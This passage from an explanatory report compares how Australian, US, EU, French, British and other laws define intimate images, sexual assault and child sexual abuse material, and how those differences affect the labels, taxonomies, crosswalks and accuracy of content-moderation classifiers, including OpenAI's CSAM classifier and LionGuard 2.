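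Hungary's parliament voted by 139 to 51 on 13 October 2026 to drop the anti-LGBT provisions. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Hungary cuts anti-LGBT legislation* (2026), the new law instead restricts anything that could seriously damage a minor's physical, mental, emotional or moral development. The old criterion was discriminatory, but a machine could have applied it fairly easily. The new one requires a judgment about harm, and any training labels based on the old rule are now wrong for Hungary. Russia, by contrast, has widened its restrictions. It banned what it calls propaganda of non-traditional sexual relations to minors in 2013 and extended the ban to all ages in 2022, so an age check would no longer satisfy its law.

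### What makes an image intimate

Laws on intimate image abuse protect the person shown, so they can apply to pictures that would be legal if that person had posted them. Three texts show how far the definitions differ.

Australia's Online Safety Act (Australian Government, 2021) covers images of the genital or anal area, even when covered by underwear, and of the breasts of a woman or a transgender or intersex person. It also covers images of people in private activities such as undressing, showering or using the toilet. In each case, the Act applies only if an ordinary reasonable person would expect privacy in the circumstances.

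The US federal definition of an intimate image is narrower than Australia's when the person is clothed. The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (US Congress, 2025) uses the definition in an earlier section of the U.S. Code, *Civil action relating to disclosure of intimate images*, which lists the uncovered genitals, pubic area, anus and post-pubescent female nipple, along with certain sexual acts. A picture of someone in underwear can therefore be intimate under Australian law but not under the US definition.

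The EU's *Directive on combating violence against women and domestic violence* (Directive 2024/1385; European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2024) covers material showing sexually explicit activities or a person's "intimate parts", a phrase it does not define. Its recitals extend the offence to audio clips, which the other two definitions leave out. The directive sets a minimum standard, and national laws differ. France, Germany and Spain have specific offences, while some other member states rely on general privacy or defamation law, according to a note by the Plataforma Portuguesa para os Direitos das Mulheres (2026), a Portuguese women's rights organisation.

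All three texts cover some AI-made images. Australia's law applies whether or not someone has altered the material, and the online safety regulator's *Image-Based Abuse Scheme Regulatory Guidance* (eSafety, 2025) includes deepfakes. It also includes a nude photograph of somebody else tagged with the victim's name, a link that no analysis of the picture alone could detect. Under the Take It Down Act, a "digital forgery" must look authentic to a reasonable person, which excludes an obvious cartoon.

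The EU offence of sharing manipulated material applies when the material makes a person appear to engage in sexually explicit activities. A realistic fake nude that shows no such activity does not fit that wording. It may still fall under the offence of sharing images of someone's intimate parts, but only if a court accepts that a generated body shows the "intimate parts of a person".

Australia's definition also includes images that show a person, in private circumstances, without the religious or cultural attire they consistently wear in public. The regulator, eSafety, gives the examples of a Muslim woman who wears a niqab and a Sikh man who wears a turban. Neither the American nor the EU text has an equivalent. eSafety points out that such an image is intimate because of the practices of the person and their community. People who share one without knowing about the attire therefore do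 not breach the Act's general prohibition, although eSafety can still order its removal. Any nudity detector would give a portrait of a bareheaded man a score close to zero, but the portrait could be an intimate image if he is a Sikh who consistently wears a turban in public.

### One beach photograph under three laws

Suppose a man photographs an adult friend on a beach and posts the picture on a public account without asking her. The table shows which of four versions of the picture each law's ban on sharing would cover.

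| The picture | Australia | US federal law | EU minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topless on a public beach | Probably not, as she could not expect privacy | No, if she chose to be topless there | Possibly, if breasts are "intimate parts" and serious harm is likely |
| Topless on a private beach | Probably | Probably, if publication harms her or he meant it to | Possibly, on the same conditions |
| In a swimsuit on a private beach, without the headscarf she always wears in public for religious reasons | Probably, if he knew about the headscarf | No | Probably not |
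| In a swimsuit on a public beach, altered with AI so that she looks topless | Possibly | Probably, if it looks authentic and publication harms her or he meant it to | Unclear |

The Australian answers for the topless pictures follow eSafety's guidance, which uses a topless bather as an example and distinguishes public beaches from private ones. The altered picture is harder to classify because the privacy requirement still applies and the scene is a public beach. The American offence has exceptions for what a person voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting and for matters of public concern.

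Directive 2024/1385 has no exception for public places. It requires that publication be likely to cause the person serious harm, and its recitals call for considering the specific circumstances. A topless photograph could therefore meet the harm requirement if it shows a schoolteacher in a small town, but not if it shows someone who posts similar pictures every summer. The material must also become accessible to the public, meaning it could reach a number of people, so sending it to one friend would probably not be enough.

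Images of the first two versions would look much the same, and neither would show who owned the beach. An image classifier would probably give both the same score, although the legal answer changes in two of the three columns.

Platforms may also remove images that the law lets them keep. The Take It Down Act requires a platform to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request, and the person asking does not have to show harm. The public-beach photograph should fall outside this duty, because the underlying definition excludes what someone voluntarily displayed in a public place. But a cautious platform will take the picture down anyway, because checking this takes time, the Act shields platforms from liability for removing lawful material in good faith, and ignoring a valid request can bring enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission.

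### Force, consent and "sex-related crimes"

Jurisdictions also define sexual assault differently, which matters most for classifiers that read text. Force-based laws require violence, a threat or something similar, while consent-based laws require only that the other person did not agree.

On 6 November 2025, France enacted a law that defines sexual assault by lack of consent, according to AP-HP's *Loi n° 2025-1057 du 6 novembre 2025* (2025), a notice from the Paris public hospital system. Article 222-22 of the Criminal Code had defined sexual assault as a sexual violation committed with violence, constraint, threat or surprise. The final text in the Sénat's *Proposition de loi modifiant la définition pénale du viol* (2025) defines it as any non-consensual sexual act. Consent must be free and informed, specific, given beforehand and revocable. Courts judge it by the circumstances and may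 not infer it from silence or a lack of reaction alone. Violence, constraint, threat and surprise remain in the article as situations in which there is no consent.

According to a Sénat report, French legislators had earlier kept consent out of the definition because they feared that trials would examine the victim's "morality" instead of the accused person's conduct. The CNCDH (2025), France's human rights commission, expected that adding consent would instead shift attention to the accused, because investigators would ask what that person had done to make sure of consent. French courts had already interpreted "constraint" and "surprise" broadly, so the new wording may change verdicts less than it suggests.

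German law uses a third test, whether the act went against the person's recognisable will. Separate provisions cover people who cannot form or express their will. The EU has not adopted any of these tests. The European Commission's 2022 proposal for the directive would have defined rape at EU level, as EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)105* shows, but the adopted text leaves the definition to national law. The directive sets a common minimum standard for criminalising the sharing of intimate images without consent, but not for rape.

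The AILuminate taxonomy has a category for "sex-related crimes". If a chatbot user asks how to continue with a partner who has gone quiet and stopped responding, a labeller applying France's old wording literally could find no violence or threat and mark the request safe. Under the new wording, silence alone does not amount to consent, so the user may be asking for help with a crime. A guard model trained on the older labels would tend to miss requests that don't mention weapons, threats or struggle.

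A consent-based definition can also cause over-blocking if the category covers any mention of a crime. Someone who writes "I froze and said nothing. Was that rape?" may well be describing an offence under French law, and needs an answer. The labelling guide therefore has to separate whether the text describes a crime under the applicable law from whether it seeks help to commit one, because a category name alone does not distinguish the two.

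### Why consent is usually missing from the content

In a written story, the author decides what the characters want and can state in the text that they consent. When a picture shows real people, their consent is a fact about them, and the file usually contains no evidence of it.

A classifier that receives only an image must give identical files the same score. If a woman posts a nude photograph of herself and a former partner later posts the same file to hurt her, the classifier will either flag both posts or allow both. One of those decisions is wrong, and more training data or a larger model cannot fix it.

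Suppose a service allows adult nudity and receives 1,000 similar nude photographs. The people shown posted 950 of them, and other people posted the remaining 50 without permission. A nudity detector that flags all 1,000 finds every abusive post, but its precision is only 5%. Now suppose the accompanying text looks suspicious in 30 of the 50 abusive posts and 19 of the others. A system that also reads the text and flags only those 49 posts raises precision to 61%, but it misses 20 of the abusive posts, so its recall is 60%.

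Consent also applies to a particular act of sharing, so a label applied to a file in good faith can still be misleading. Under the Take It Down Act, a person's agreement to the creation of an image does not establish consent to its publication, and neither does their having shown it to someone else. Australia requires consent to be express, voluntary and informed, and a person who once agreed to publication can later file an objection with the regulator. A photograph correctly labeled "consensual" when it was collected may therefore no longer fit that label.

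A service can avoid having to judge consent by banning all nudity, as many do, but it would then block the 950 lawful photographs above and still miss the image of the Australian woman without her headscarf. Developers of image generators have an easier choice. They can refuse every request to undress a photograph of a real person, and few of those refusals would block something the person had agreed to. Minnesota has taken a similar approach by banning services that let users "nudify" an identifiable person. Mai and colleagues describe the ban as a rule about what the service does, whatever its intended purpose.

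### Evidence from outside the file

A system that has to decide whether an image is consensual needs information from someone who knows, most directly the person shown. A removal request under the Take It Down Act must contain a signature, enough detail to locate the image, a statement of good-faith belief that it is not consensual, and contact information. Such a request is much better evidence than a classifier's score, but it arrives only after publication and only if the victim finds the image, and a false request can look just like a true one.

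Once a platform has accepted a report, it can find other copies of the image using a perceptual hash, a compact fingerprint that matches visually similar images. A match identifies the image but not who posted the new copy or why. The poster could be the person shown or a lawyer submitting evidence.

The U.S. Code defines commercial pornographic content by reference to a law that requires producers to check performers' identities and ages and keep records of them. A platform could ask uploaders for those records and a signed release. Amateurs rarely have either, and a release signed for one website may not cover another.

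Mai and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute and MIT, published their list of open problems in November 2026, drawing on the law of England and Wales and of the United States. Their technical questions concern facts related to consent, starting with whether an AI-made picture shows a real, identifiable person. If it doesn't, there is no victim whose consent could be missing. They do not propose a way to infer consent from an image.

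Existing guidance does not specify how close the likeness to a real person must be, which features count or whether software has to agree with a human investigator. One study matched synthetic faces to real faces in the training data of six systems. Reviewers found that some of the matches contained no visible face, and they disagreed about others. US law also accepts a birthmark or another recognisable feature as identification, but it is unclear whether such marks are reliable in generated images. A classifier could therefore correctly identify a picture as sexual and AI-made without establishing whether the law on intimate images applies.

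The two jurisdictions also differ on when an offence occurs. England and Wales punish making an intimate image without consent, whether or not AI is used, whereas Mai and colleagues find that US federal law covers distributing such an image but not making or possessing it. A check inside an image generator can therefore prevent an offence in London, while in New York no federal offence would occur until the image was distributed, although state law may add its own rules.

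Detectors are difficult to test because researchers cannot ethically, and often cannot lawfully, handle real abuse images. They use substitutes instead, including pictures of consenting adults. Mai and colleagues list as an open problem whether results on such substitutes carry over to real cases. There is reason to doubt that they do for consent, because everyone in the substitute pictures agreed. A detector can therefore score perfectly on them without distinguishing consensual images from abusive ones.

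## Who labels child abuse images, and under which law

In most countries, developers commit a crime if they hold child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and pictures of consenting adults are a poor substitute for training a classifier to recognise it. Developers therefore depend on a few hotlines, police units and government databases, whose staff label images under their own country's law. A classifier trained on one of these archives learns that country's legal definition, and companies may then run it on uploads from anywhere.

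### Who may hold the images

A company can find copies of known child abuse images by comparing hashes. A new image has no matching hash, so the company needs a classifier to find it, and someone has to train that classifier on examples. *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) sets out who may do which parts of this work, mainly from a US perspective.

| | General public | AI developers | Reporting hotlines | Police |
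|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access CSAM | No | Only in limited cases | Yes | Yes |
| Access hashes of it | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Train a model on it | No | Only in limited cases | Yes | Yes |
| Generate it | No | No | No | Yes |

The limited cases include partnerships in which a hotline or police force gives a developer secure access for a defined purpose. A company may sometimes train a detector on embeddings (lists of numbers that a model computes from an image) extracted from CSAM found on its own platform. A commercial classifier from Hive and the child-safety nonprofit Thorn uses embeddings when it runs. According to Hive's *CSAM Detection*, the system computes the embedding, permanently deletes the original file and classifies the embedding.

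Keeping only embeddings protects people from seeing the images, but it also makes labels hard to correct, because nobody can tell from a list of numbers whether the person shown was an adult. If a country changes its law, the developer has to ask whoever holds the originals to relabel them.

An archive usually supplies both positive examples, which its staff judged illegal, and negative ones, many of which were reported but judged legal. *Detecting sexually explicit content* (Gutfeter, Gajewska and Pacut, 2024) used 7,688 fully annotated images from NASK-Dyżurnet, Poland's hotline. Of these, 2,770 were counted as neutral, including 1,206 that contained nudity or mild erotica. A model learns more about where the legal line falls from these borderline images than from ordinary holiday photos, but they are also the images that another country's staff would be most likely to label differently.

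### Labels in three countries

British police sort illegal images into Categories A, B and C, which come from sentencing guidelines and run from most to least serious. Analysts first compare hashes of seized files with those in the national Child Abuse Image Database (CAID). For each file without a match, they decide whether it shows a child and whether it is "indecent", the British legal term, and then choose a category. They can add newly identified images to CAID, which developers may later use to train classifiers.

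The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the UK's hotline, labels drawings and other non-photographic images "prohibited", in line with a separate UK offence that covers them. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* covers 491 reports from 2025 that contained realistic AI-generated material. In these reports, analysts found 8,029 criminal images and videos and another 82 that were "prohibited". AI-generated images can therefore fall under either UK label.

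The Polish hotline sorts images into ten main classes. Six carry the tag "CSAM": sexual posing, minors only, minors & adults, in the presence of a minor, focus, and other. The remaining four are adult pornography, child erotism, child nudity, and other neutral. Staff can add tags, including one for the age of the youngest person, and they mark individual people and body parts in some images.

Gutfeter and colleagues trained their classifier on three classes instead of all ten: "sexual activity", "sexual posing" and "neutral". They reduced the scheme because some classes were too small (one had fewer than 50 images) and other datasets used coarser labels. A separate model would estimate age, and the full system would report CSAM only if it detected both a minor and sexually explicit content.

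The merger built a legal judgment into the classifier. The neutral class includes nudity without erotic context and erotic pictures without visible nudity, so it appears to cover "child erotism" and "child nudity". Yet most countries in INHOPE's survey prohibit sexualised images of children, and in some of them part of what this classifier was trained to label neutral would be criminal.

The classifier's overall accuracy would change little even if it got an entire legal category wrong. The best version was 90.17% accurate at separating sexually explicit images from the rest. The "child erotism" category contained about 250 images, so if another country's law reversed every one of those labels, accuracy on the 7,688 test images would change by about three percentage points at most.

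The project's definition of "sexually explicit" also differed from that of a public dataset of adult pornography. Many frames that the dataset labelled pornographic did not qualify under the Polish definition, which counts posing as explicit only if the genitals or anal area are visible and disregards breasts. The researchers had to use another group's annotations to select suitable frames. Even with these frames, pretraining on the adult material alone lowered accuracy on the hotline's images, although combining it with ordinary photographs raised accuracy slightly.

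In the United States, online companies must report apparent violations of federal child pornography law to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC also gives companies hash lists. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* names three of them, covering known child sexual abuse material (CSAM), exploitative content and generative AI CSAM. Judging by its name, the exploitative content list seems to cover images that exploit a child but do not necessarily meet the legal definition. If so, a company that blocked everything on all three lists would be enforcing a broader standard than the statute, perhaps deliberately.

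NCMEC lists AI-generated material separately, but NCMEC's *Briefly* argues that partly or wholly synthetic CSAM should face the same prohibitions on production, possession and distribution as other CSAM. The separate label records where an image came from, which may help investigators without affecting whether a platform should remove it.

Companies reporting to the CyberTipline can also use an industry code with the values A1, A2, B1 and B2. The letter indicates a broad age group and the number indicates a type of content. In the British scheme, the letter indicates severity, not age. A crosswalk (a table that maps one taxonomy's categories onto another's) that matched "Category A" to "A1" and "A2" would therefore confuse severity with age. A correct crosswalk would need the age group for each image classified under the British scheme. Hotlines have developed shared labels to deal with such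 mismatches.

A label can also mislead within one country. Kale and colleagues cite more than 440,000 reports to NCMEC of AI-generated material in the first half of 2025. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, explains that about 380,000 of them came from Amazon, which had ticked a box marked "Generative AI" after finding known images of real victims in data collected for training AI models. At least 78% of the reports with that box ticked involved no AI-generated CSAM. The box was accurate if it meant "found while developing generative AI", but most of the labels would be wrong if used to train a detector of synthetic images.

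The Hive and Thorn classifier uses three labels, which Hive's *CSAM Detection API Reference* lists as "pornography", "csam" and "other". The three scores add up to 1, so if the model can't determine whether a person in a pornographic image is 17 or 19, it has to divide the score between "pornography" and "csam". A score of 0.5 for "csam" could therefore reflect doubt about the person's age, doubt about whether the image is sexual enough, or disagreement among the people who labelled similar images. A reviewer would handle each of these differently but can't distinguish them from the score alone.

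### How closely trained analysts agree

Labels from an archive are useful only if the people who assign them apply the law consistently. *The challenges of identifying and classifying child sexual exploitation material* (Kloess, Woodhams and Hamilton-Giachritsis, 2021) tested this with five analysts from one British police force, who all did this work every day and had between three and a half and twelve years of experience.

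The head of their unit chose 100 files from closed cases that had ended in convictions, aiming for a range of ages and severity. Each analyst worked alone, recording whether the file showed a child, the child's approximate age and the file's category (A, B or C). Agreement was moderate to good on age and very good on category.

They agreed less about age, which decides whether an image counts as CSAM at all, but age estimates can vary without changing the legal result. Two analysts whose estimates of a young child's age differ by two years will still both say "under 18" and can choose the same category. Near 18, the same difference can move an image from "adult pornography" to "CSAM". Kloess and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which medical experts and lay people tried to judge whether women in lawful pornography were under or over 18. Both groups did badly, and the experts did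 no better than the lay people.

The files came from convictions, so the test probably contained few of the borderline images that a platform's classifier has to deal with. In an earlier, broader study by Kloess and other researchers, five police staff worked in pairs. Both members of a pair labelled the same images, between 1,212 and 2,233 per pair, and decided whether each one showed a child and was indecent. Agreement ranged from 87% to 95%, and a classifier trained on either person's labels would learn that person's choices on the disputed images.

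After the labelling exercise, the researchers interviewed the five analysts about 24 of the files and grouped their answers into three themes: establishing the presence of a child, ambiguity of context, and "coding within legal parameters". The third theme concerns how well an image fits the legal categories. British analysts have to use A, B or C, though Kloess and colleagues consider the value of that scheme debatable. Two of the 24 images could have gone into either A or B, depending on how an analyst interpreted one element of the definition. More experience would not necessarily settle such a case, because the difficulty is in the wording.

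Similar difficulties arise in the United States. Kloess and colleagues cite a telephone survey of investigators about cases that had not led to an arrest. The investigators mostly had trouble deciding whether images met their state's definition, particularly when there was nudity without a clear sexual focus or when the person was an older teenager.

Five colleagues in one police unit reached very good agreement, which shows that trained people can apply one country's categories consistently, but not that Polish or American analysts would label the same files equivalently. If anything, consistent labelling makes the national rule easier for a classifier to learn, so the classifier will follow it more closely in places where it is not the law.

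### OpenAI's classifier

Until recently, a company that bought a CSAM classifier had little chance of finding out what its labels meant. OpenAI partly changed this on 16 November 2026, when it released an image classifier that is free for approved organisations. *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced the classifier along with guidance for developers and support for investigators. OpenAI (2026) also published a model card, a document that describes how a model works, which data went into it and how well it performs. ROOST, a nonprofit that makes open-source safety tools and was a partner in the launch, calls it the first model card for any CSAM classifier in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026).

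*OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model card defines the classifier's categories. A company in another country can therefore compare them with local law. The card also mentions additional internal signals for severe subcategories, which suggests that OpenAI itself uses more detailed labels than it offers to customers.

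NCMEC helped OpenAI design the classifier and gave it controlled access to data from past cases for training and evaluation. NCMEC receives reports about users all over the world, but companies send them because US law requires it, so the positive examples presumably reflect American definitions and reporting habits, wherever the uploaders lived. Rodriguez and colleagues expect classifiers trained on the UK's CAID to perform differently, but they give no measurements.

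OpenAI's own rules are another possible influence. *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) prohibits users from sexualising anyone under 18 and bans CSAM "whether or not any portion is AI generated". This covers fictional stories and role-play as well as pictures, so it is broader than the US statutory definition of child pornography.

The conditions for access also extend American practice to other countries. ROOST reports that OpenAI approves only organisations that can review flagged images and report them to NCMEC, the American clearinghouse. A Japanese or German platform using the classifier would therefore need to be able to report to NCMEC, in addition to whatever its own law requires. However, OpenAI's developer guide mentions local hotlines as an alternative for reporting in general, and warns that legal duties vary by jurisdiction.

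**The AI-generated signal.** The classifier estimates whether an image is CSAM and gives a separate signal for whether it may be AI-generated. OpenAI told customers that no other broadly available classifier had such a signal, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). The signal could help investigators work out whether a real child is in danger. It is much less useful for applying the laws compared earlier, because a photorealistic AI image and an AI-made cartoon would both trigger it.

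**Drawings.** SafetyKit, a company that tried the classifier before its release, found that it detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. This is a good result for a platform that bans all such images. But where drawings do not count as CSAM, a correct detection can be a false positive under local law. To apply the local rule, a platform would have to know that the flagged image was a drawing, and the AI-generated signal isn't enough to establish this, because people also draw by hand.

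**Fewer flags.** OpenAI compared the classifier with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded. It estimated that the new one would flag 48% fewer images while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. (In 2025 OpenAI said it was using Thorn's classifier for uploads, so that was probably the older tool.)

Suppose the old tool flagged 1,000 images, of which 200 were abusive. The new one would flag 520 and still find about 200, so its precision would rise from 20% to 38%. Newsroom America reports the same result another way, saying that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse. The smaller number of flagged images matters a great deal to the people who review them, but the comparison does not measure how many abusive images both tools missed.

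Two other early users reported results that are hard to compare with SafetyKit's or with each other. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new CSAM, which measures precision. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, a rate that depends as much on the company's ban policy as on the classifier.

According to ROOST, the model card says that the classifier performs worse on images of the youngest children and for some demographic groups, and that OpenAI has not tested it on video. It also explains why precision on a prepared test set can differ greatly from precision on real traffic.

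Abusive images are rare among ordinary uploads, so a classifier can have much lower precision on them than on a balanced test set. Suppose a classifier finds 85% of abusive images and wrongly flags one lawful image in 1,000. On a test set with 1,000 images of each kind, it would flag 850 abusive images and one lawful one, for a precision of 99.9%. Among a million uploads of which 100 are abusive, it would flag 85 abusive images and about 1,000 lawful ones, for a precision of about 8%. A modest difference in definitions can also have a large effect. If another jurisdiction allowed a type of image that made up one upload in 10,000, and the classifier flagged every such image, it would add 100 wrongful flags, more than the number of abusive images it found.

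OpenAI's general moderation model can't replace the new classifier. OpenAI lists its "sexual/minors" category as text-only, and an image sent without text scores 0 in that category. An operator who didn't know this could mistake the zero for a finding that the image was lawful. OpenAI tells developers not to send suspected CSAM to the general model at all.

### A difference in recall between racial groups

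In the model card's most troubling result, the main CSAM signal correctly flagged about 61.3% of positive images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups that OpenAI reported. The classifier therefore missed about 38.7% of the images tagged as Black, roughly two and a half to four times the rate for the other groups.

Rodriguez and colleagues do not attribute this gap to legal definitions, and it has not been shown to come from them. All the images compared were positives under the same labelling scheme, but the classifier missed more of them in one group. A difference between, say, British and American law would not by itself produce that pattern. The training data may have contained too few images from that group, or the images may have differed in quality or in the ages shown. The published figures don't establish which explanation is right.

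One possible cause worth investigating is how old the children look. Kloess and colleagues point out that physical development varies with genetics, nutrition and many other factors. A model that overestimated some children's ages would score their images as adult pornography, even though the legal limit of 18 had not changed. Testing this would require comparing the model's errors across groups of the same known age.

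Rodriguez and colleagues caution that how much the gap affects children in practice depends on how closely the test set resembles real cases, and that the racial tags follow US categories, which do not measure physical appearance. A company outside the United States can't simply apply the figures to its own population. It also can't assume that a different product would do better, because other developers have not published comparable results.

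The paper supports OpenAI's decision to publish, and at least one of its authors, Camille François, works for ROOST, the launch partner, so its favourable view of the model card is not entirely independent. Still, it gives the most attention to the card's least flattering number, and asks OpenAI to investigate the cause and demonstrate improvement.

An archive's contents depend not only on the law but also on what people report and what investigators seize. In the Polish data, about 45% of the people marked in images were girls and 3% were boys. Gutfeter and colleagues made sure both sexes appeared in each of their test groups, but they couldn't create examples that the hotline had never received.

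### Testing without possessing or generating the material

Outside researchers can't download OpenAI's test set to check its figures because of the ban on possession. Kale and colleagues note that no standard test set exists. ROOST has started a study, led by Rebecca Portnoff, one of that paper's two lead authors, of the accuracy of CSAM detection tools. The model card also calls for shared, independent benchmarks.

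Researchers can get round the problem by sending the classifier to the archive. Gutfeter and colleagues ran their models on an isolated server belonging to the Polish hotline and received only aggregated results. They could look at lawful images that the model had wrongly flagged, such as ordinary photographs of people eating or of rooms with a bed, but not at the illegal images it had missed. They assumed that some of the hotline's labels were wrong but could not find out which.

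The same arrangement could measure how much national definitions matter. Archives in several countries could each run the same classifier and report its errors by local label. The results would also differ because the archives hold different images. To separate the two causes, staff in each country would have to label the same set of images, which would require legal permission to share them.

Testing an image generator poses a different problem, because a successful attack on its safeguards creates an illegal image. OpenAI states that US law makes it illegal to red-team AI models with CSAM, "even simulated". (Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail.) Hotlines may hold existing material but, according to Kale and colleagues, can't directly assess whether a generator can produce such material. The police can assess this, but may lack the money or technical expertise.

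In November 2025 the British government announced an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, including the IWF, to test whether models can produce child sexual abuse material. The amendment would protect testers designated by ministers but would not create a general exemption for research.

In the EU, whether developers can legally test safeguards against child abuse images depends on the member state, because the AI Act's ban leaves national defences in place. The recitals of Directive 2011/93/EU allow national law to provide a defence for conduct with a medical, scientific or similar purpose, so a test lawful in one member state may be a crime in another. Developers may therefore be unable to directly test the safeguards that the AI Act expects of them in the country where they work. OpenAI has supported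 a bill in New York State that would give similar work clear legal protection.

Without permission, developers either avoid direct testing or use harmless stand-ins. Kale and colleagues trained image generators on separate photographs of blond people and of people wearing glasses. The models could then generate blond people wearing glasses, although the training data contained no examples of the combination. This suggests removing illegal images from training data may not be enough if a model can combine lawful concepts into something illegal. Another group, which Kale and colleagues cite, used glasses as a stand-in for nudity. Its models could still generate children wearing glasses after the researchers removed 94% of the images of children.

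Harmless stand-ins are useful for studying whether a model can combine two concepts, but they can't test how safeguards handle legal boundaries. Whether someone is wearing glasses is usually clear and doesn't depend on the country, but it is often uncertain whether a generated person looks under 18 or whether a pose is sexual, and the legal consequences differ between countries. A developer could therefore show that its safeguards stop a model from combining two harmless concepts and still not know how they handle an image that one country bans and another allows.

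## How text classifiers divide up sexual harm, and what merging their datasets does

Developers of text classifiers can usually collect, label and share their training examples, which developers of CSAM image classifiers mostly can't do. Text classifier developers can pool dozens of public datasets, but they first have to decide which categories match, and the categories for sexual harm match poorly.

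### Five taxonomies compared

Llama Guard 3 separates child sexual exploitation, sex-related crimes and sexual content, as does AILuminate, the MLCommons safety test. OpenAI's moderation model has only two categories for sexual content, "sexual" and "sexual/minors". It has no category for sexual crime, although its "illicit" category, which covers advice on committing illicit acts, may catch some requests for help committing one.

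*Shieldstral* describes a guard model that answers a yes/no question about a text or an image. Its developers tested it on a taxonomy with six narrow sexual categories. *LIONGUARD 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a text classifier that the Singapore government runs on its own systems. It handles English, Chinese, Malay and some Tamil, and grades sexual text by who should be able to read it.

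| Taxonomy | Adult sexual content | Sexual crime | Sexual content about children | Age, law or consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | Sexual content | Sex-related crimes | Child sexual exploitation | Age 18; consent, for intimate images |
| Llama Guard 3 | Sexual content | Sex-related crimes | Child sexual exploitation | None specified |
| OpenAI moderation | Sexual | No category of its own | Sexual/minors | Age 18 |
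| Shieldstral's test | Pornography; erotic content | Sexual assault; sexual harassment | CSAM; child grooming | None in the category names |
| LionGuard 2 | Sexual, in two levels | Sexual, misconduct or both | No category of its own | Age 16, for the reader; Singapore law |

OpenAI's "sexual/minors" category covers sexual content that includes anyone under 18, and AILuminate uses the same age limit. Llama Guard 3 refers only to "children", so a labeller has to decide whether a 17-year-old is one. LionGuard 2 divides sexual content into two levels, regardless of the age of the people in the text. The lower level covers sexual discussion that may be a concern for readers under 16, and the upper level covers explicit material.

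LionGuard 2 is the only one of the five that refers to a particular country's law. Its labelling instructions define illegal activity by Singapore law and take their list of protected traits from Singapore's constitution and employment guidelines. Sexuality is not on that list, so abuse aimed at gay people counts as an "insult" and not as "hateful". A developer in a country that protects sexuality would want the "hateful" label, but can at least see from the instructions why LionGuard 2 uses "insult".

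Llama Guard 3's definition of sex-related crimes includes prostitution without specifying a jurisdiction. Selling sex is legal in Germany, where sex workers have to register, and a crime in most of the United States. Someone in Germany who asks how to register could therefore have their question classified under sex-related crimes. The definition also lists sexual assault without specifying whether it requires force or only a lack of consent, so what the model classifies as assault depends on its training examples and who labelled them.

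OpenAI's definition of "sexual" excludes sex education and wellness, so a factual question about how contraception works is safe under it. LionGuard 2's lower level expressly includes factual education on sex, so the same question is "sexual" there. Each label is correct under its definition. If a developer merges the two datasets and matches the categories by name, the training set will contain sex education labelled both ways.

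Sexual harassment is also hard to match, because the taxonomies classify it differently. Llama Guard 3 treats it as a sex-related crime, Shieldstral's test places it under sexual violence, and Cisco's taxonomy includes it in harassment. To compare definitions of harassment, Berlin and Swanda had to assemble Llama Guard 3's definition from parts of three categories.

### Following a label through a merge

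Tan and colleagues published a crosswalk to compare LionGuard 2 with six other moderation systems. It maps each system's categories, and those of several public test sets, onto LionGuard 2's. The table shows the entries for sexual content and child abuse. BeaverTails, SimpleSafetyTests and SORRY-Bench are public collections of harmful prompts or conversations.

| Original label | Source | Category in LionGuard 2 |
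|---|---|---|
| Sexual | OpenAI moderation | Sexual |
| Sexual/minors | OpenAI moderation | Sexual |
| Sex-related crimes | Llama Guard 3 | Sexual and illegal misconduct |
| Child sexual exploitation | Llama Guard 3 | Sexual and illegal misconduct |
| Sexual crimes | SORRY-Bench | Sexual |
| Child-related crimes | SORRY-Bench | Illegal misconduct |
| Child abuse | BeaverTails | Illegal misconduct |
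| Child abuse | SimpleSafetyTests | Illegal misconduct |

Merging the datasets puts sexual content about minors from OpenAI's dataset in the same category as adult sexual content, but puts "child abuse" from BeaverTails with fraud and drug offences. Similar texts can therefore end up in unrelated categories depending on which dataset they came from. Llama Guard 3's child exploitation label maps to both categories, which preserves more of its meaning. But its label for sex-related crimes maps to the same two, so nobody can tell from the merged categories whether the victim was a child.

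These choices are understandable. LionGuard 2 has no category for sexual content about children, so any mapping of "sexual/minors" would lose information. "Child abuse" can also cover beating and neglect, so putting all of it under "sexual" would have been a mistake too.

The loss matters most to a service that allows adult sexual content. Suppose a developer merges 1,000 texts labelled "sexual" and 50 labelled "sexual/minors" under the single label "sexual". A classifier trained on the merged dataset has one category for both. The service must either switch that category off and let through sexual texts involving minors, or leave it on and block the adult content its rules allow. With the original labels, the developer could have trained a classifier that blocked only the texts involving minors.

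Tan and colleagues used the crosswalk only for evaluation, where it affects scores for individual categories more than the overall verdict of safe or unsafe. For training, they relabelled the texts using three language models, chosen from six because they agreed best with six human annotators, and kept only the texts that all three models labelled the same way. They report that requiring unanimous labels worked better than a majority vote. This requirement also removes the texts on which the models disagreed, which probably include many near the boundary of a category, so the classifier trains on fewer of these borderline texts.

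The labelling instructions don't settle how to label some sexual crimes. They allow a text to have several labels, but they define misconduct as conduct that the other five categories don't cover. A request for help with a sexual offence could therefore be labelled as sexual alone, or as both sexual and illegal.

Relabelling did not make every outside dataset useful. A classifier trained only on Singaporean comments reached an average F1 of 80.3, one trained only on public English datasets reached 45.3, and one trained on both reached 81.5. Adding some public datasets lowered F1 by as much as 30%, so Tan and colleagues left them out. A language model had already relabelled those datasets for LionGuard 2, so conflicting categories are unlikely to fully explain the drop. The texts themselves were probably too different from what Singaporeans write.

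### A merge that can't be undone

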